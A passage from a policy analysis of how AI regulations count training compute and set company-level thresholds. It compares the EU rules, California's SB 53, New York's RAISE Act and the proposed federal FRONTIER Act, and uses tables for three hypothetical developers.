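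Under a whole-project count, the burden falls on developers close to the threshold. Running DeepSeek's tests of multi-token prediction three times to confirm the result would take about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the EU threshold. A company already at 9.8 × 10^24 would cross the threshold by doing this, so it would have a reason to run the tests once and accept a less certain result, or to rely on someone else's figures.

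Safety experiments raise the same difficulty, but how much depends on the experiment. Comparing two versions of a model's safety fine-tuning takes little compute. But a developer may have to pre-train a large model twice to find out whether removing dangerous material from the pre-training data makes it safer, and a whole-project count would then nearly double the model's total. A final-run count would exclude the discarded version, and the Commission's rule probably would too.

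Casper and colleagues would exempt work that reduces risk without adding capability. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety techniques as a category, because they are often hard to distinguish from techniques that make a model more capable. In the comparison of filtered and unfiltered data, for example, the second training run produces another capable model regardless of what the researchers wanted to learn from it.

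Companies raised related concerns when the Commission consulted on its draft guidelines between 22 April and 22 May 2025. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a proposal to add the compute used to modify another company's model to the compute behind the original. It warned that developers might avoid minor safety changes to stay under the threshold. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a company that modifies someone else's model now takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so small safety changes should no longer trigger those duties.

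The same response asked the Commission to stop counting compute used for synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use all of a generated dataset in the final training data, and that isolating the compute behind the part they do use is technically infeasible. If that is right, tracing hundreds of small experiments to particular models would be even harder. But Hugging Face published a breakdown of its work on SmolLM3, and Anthropic has sorted a week of its research computing by purpose, so at least some developers can keep such records. The response did not discuss discarded branches, but there was little reason to, because the draft already left out research and test runs that came before the large pre-training run.

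In a 2025 workshop paper comparing their principles with the Commission's draft guidelines, Casper and colleagues criticised the exclusion of discarded branches. They read the draft as counting the compute used to train teacher models, and supported that. The Commission decided otherwise in the final guidelines.

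## Setting the threshold for the developer instead of the model

If a regulator measured resources across a whole company, nobody would have to divide experiments among models. One total would cover final runs, ablations and failures, and the company would bear the legal duties. But so far, American lawmakers have mostly used company size to narrow which developers a compute threshold covers. Under California's SB 53 and the leading federal bill, a developer's size matters only if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that has not done so could spend billions of dollars on exploration without being covered by either.

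### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for company-level rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They propose that rules for the most advanced AI apply to large developers, which a regulator would identify by something like annual R&D spending.

They argue that training compute is becoming both a worse guide to capability and harder to define. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering and beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also list questions that a compute rule has to settle, including two about discarded work. One is whether repeated compute counts twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint. The other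 is whether compute spent on an experimental technique counts if the technique brings no gain. They think such questions have too many plausible answers, so two states with the same threshold could answer them differently, and a model could be covered in one state and exempt in the other.

Their other main argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or two models that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Exploratory work can create the first of these dangers, because a discarded branch can reveal a valuable method even if nobody ever uses its weights.

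They compare AI with banking. American regulators supervise many financial firms as companies, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because medicines take years to develop and rarely become more dangerous after they are made.

Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The spending includes "any activity intended to develop or train" such models, so failed experiments count too. The intention test is easier to apply here than in the EU's recital, because a company only has to show what kind of research it was doing.

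*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a high compute threshold already exempts smaller developers. But Caputo (2025) warns that rules built on pre-training will weaken as developers turn to other methods, so a separate company test may still be needed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The list of companies may change slowly, but compute budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown three- to fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold of $1 billion would soon cover companies well behind the leaders.

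### Revenue and training costs in state law

SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But it is almost useless for estimating how much exploration a developer does. A developer could run twice as many failed experiments without changing its revenue, and a company can have high revenue from advertising or phones while doing little AI research.

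New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, came closer to measuring a developer's AI resources. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, a test that the 2026 amendments dropped. The total combined spending on several models but probably left out most exploration, since a small ablation doesn't train a frontier model. An abandoned run that had itself passed the compute threshold would more plausibly have counted.

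### The FRONTIER Act

A bill now before Congress counts exploratory spending. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with a compute test like California's, then divides developers into tiers by revenue and "AI-related development expenditures". Both are measured over the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents |
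| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

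Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, are the bill's two main sponsors.

Failed experiments almost certainly count as development spending. The definition covers money a company pays for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, and it doesn't require the work to succeed or lead to a released model. Safety testing counts too, although Casper and colleagues would exempt much of it. A company also can't shrink its total by recording research as an asset and spreading the cost over several years.

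Counting exploration could move even a leading company up a tier. Epoch AI estimates, partly by projection, that OpenAI spent a total of $14 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and 2025. If final runs took 9.6% of that, the share estimated for 2024, they cost about $1.3 billion. If only final runs counted, OpenAI would meet the spending test for the large tier but fall far short of the $10 billion required for the very large tier. With exploration included, its compute spending would exceed $10 billion even without salaries.

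The spending test, however, matters only once a developer passes the compute test, and the bill's compute test has the same gap about abandoned branches as SB 53's. The federal text may be even narrower on abandoned runs because, unlike SB 53, it doesn't mention how large a run the company intended. It covers a company that "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and defines that as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that gave up before reaching that figure could argue that it never began to train a frontier model.

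### The June draft and the bill's progress

The bill grew out of a much broader House proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the draft has not yet been formally introduced, and some groups already oppose it.

The draft's definitions of covered developers used a revenue test rather than a test of development spending. A developer with a model above 10^26 operations was a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and a "large" one only if they had more than $500 million. A laboratory with no revenue would have owed none of the duties of a frontier developer, no matter how much it spent or how large its model was.

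The draft's compute definition was also slightly less favourable to counting discarded work, because it counted modifications that a developer applied "to such model", meaning the frontier model itself. The July bill went back to California's phrase, "a preceding foundation model", which leaves more room to count fine-tuning that the developer later drops.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The advocacy group ARI welcomed it with reservations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to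 FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The outcome also matters for the state tests, because the bill would bar states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets.

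### Three companies

Three hypothetical companies show how these tests differ. The first is rich but has released only a small model. The second is a little-known laboratory that does a lot of exploratory work and sells nothing. The third follows a leading developer's recipe at low cost.

| | Rich company | Laboratory | Copyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | None | $30 million |
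| AI development spending last year | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| AI development spending over three years | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $80 million |
| All research and training compute last year (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Final run of its largest model (FLOP) | 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

The next table applies the tests, using a final-run count for each model. The company-wide compute test is hypothetical.

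| Test | Rich company | Laboratory | Copyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^25 (EU) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model above 10^26 (SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, basic duties) | No | No | No |
| Revenue above $500 million, on its own | Yes | No | No |
| Model above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million (SB 53, heavier duties) | No | No | No |
| More than $100 million spent on training frontier models (first RAISE Act) | No | No | No |
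| More than 10^26 operations across the company in a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than $1 billion in development spending in a year (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | No | No | No |

Covering the rich company may be reasonable. It has the money and chips to train a much larger model next year, so a regulator has reason to ask how it protects its research and what it plans to build. Requiring it to test its small model for weapons risks would be harder to justify. If all its research went into a narrow product such as translation software, the sample rule from Ball and Ramakrishnan would not cover it, because that rule counts only spending on models with broad abilities.

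Exploratory compute is most revealing in the laboratory's case, but neither the two American laws nor the federal bill covers it. If the laboratory enlarged its final run from 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would impose their basic duties but not their heavier ones, because it has no revenue. Its $2.5 billion of development spending is two and a half times what the federal bill requires for the large tier, but it falls below the bill's $50 million revenue floor. That floor may be meant to protect start-ups, though one with billions to spend doesn't obviously need protecting. The first version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the laboratory, since the larger run would cost about $140 million to $670 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions, but the June draft would have exempted it entirely.

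Every company-level test misses a developer that copies other companies' methods, because its own budget doesn't reflect the exploration those companies paid for. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, such a developer could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that a leader trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer to that problem and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

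### Chip prices and company boundaries

The result of a spending test depends on the price a company pays for computing. Within the range of chip prices that Denain and Wu assumed, one laboratory could spend $600 million and another $1.2 billion on identical experiments, and only the second would exceed a $1 billion threshold. Spending would also understate how much computing a laboratory does if its investor supplies chips at a discount.

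The price of compute also falls over time. At the rate Barnett found, $1 billion would buy roughly 2.2 times as many operations after three years, so a developer could do more than twice as much exploration without reaching the threshold. Under the House of Representatives bill, the responsible official at the Commerce Department must review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account cheaper training and more efficient algorithms and hardware. The official may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Rising budgets could justify an increase, but efficiency gains would often call for a reduction because they let a developer reach a dangerous ability for less money.

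A company-wide count of operations would avoid the problem of prices. It would also be easier to check than a count for each model, because an inspector could compare it with the company's chip records without asking which model each experiment served. The company would still have to separate research computing from computing for customers, but Anthropic's published breakdown of its research computing suggests this is feasible. Unlike a spending test, an operation count leaves out staff and data. It also misses research done by contractors, unless the rule explicitly covers them.

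Companies could try to escape either measure by splitting up. If a group divides $1.4 billion of research equally between two subsidiaries, neither reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such splits. Labour law, for instance, can treat closely connected firms as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

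The federal bill counts the spending of "affiliates" but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition could exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of the rule, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "directly or". Independent firms that share findings are a harder problem, and a definition of affiliates would not cover them.

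### Duties that need a model

A company can register, protect its secrets and pay for an audit without anyone deciding which of its models is dangerous, but safety testing requires someone to choose a model to test. The federal bill uses compute to make that choice. A large developer's safety framework has to cover each of its frontier models, and developers have to publish a report when they release a new one. Both duties apply to individual models, so a regulator still has to know which computing operations count toward each one.

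Ball and Ramakrishnan would reduce this dependence by requiring a covered company to report at regular intervals on any important new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or deploying. The company would also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to cause a large gain in ability or a serious risk of harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. Unlike most release-based rules, this duty could cover a discarded branch as long as the company kept the weights.

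A company with hundreds of stored checkpoints can't test all of them thoroughly, so it would need to screen them with simpler tests or use their training compute to decide which ones to examine closely. If it uses training compute, it makes sense to count the compute that produced each checkpoint's own weights, because the company's failed experiments elsewhere are no reason to pick one checkpoint over another.

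### Combining the tests

Lawmakers can join a company test to a model test with either "and" or "or". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use "and" for their heavier duties, which keeps the number of regulated companies small but excludes any that meet only one test. With "or", a developer would be covered if it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI development. That would cover both the rich company and the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both forms, as well as a rule in which one large model triggers duties for the whole company. They think this third rule could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

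An "or" rule would cover more companies, so it works best if the two tests trigger different duties. A developer with high spending or high company-wide compute could have to register, secure its research and file an itemised account of its computing. A model's own compute, excluding exploration, could determine whether it needs full safety tests. Exploratory compute would then count once, toward the company's total, and nobody would have to assign it to a model.

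The rich company would register and explain its plans without running costly tests on a small model. The laboratory would come under supervision before its first model passed 10^26, and it would gain nothing by calling a successful branch a failure, since the money would count either way. The copyist would still avoid regulation if the model threshold were 10^26. To cover it, a regulator would need a lower model threshold, such as the EU's 10^25, or a power like the European Commission's to designate a model based on what it can do.
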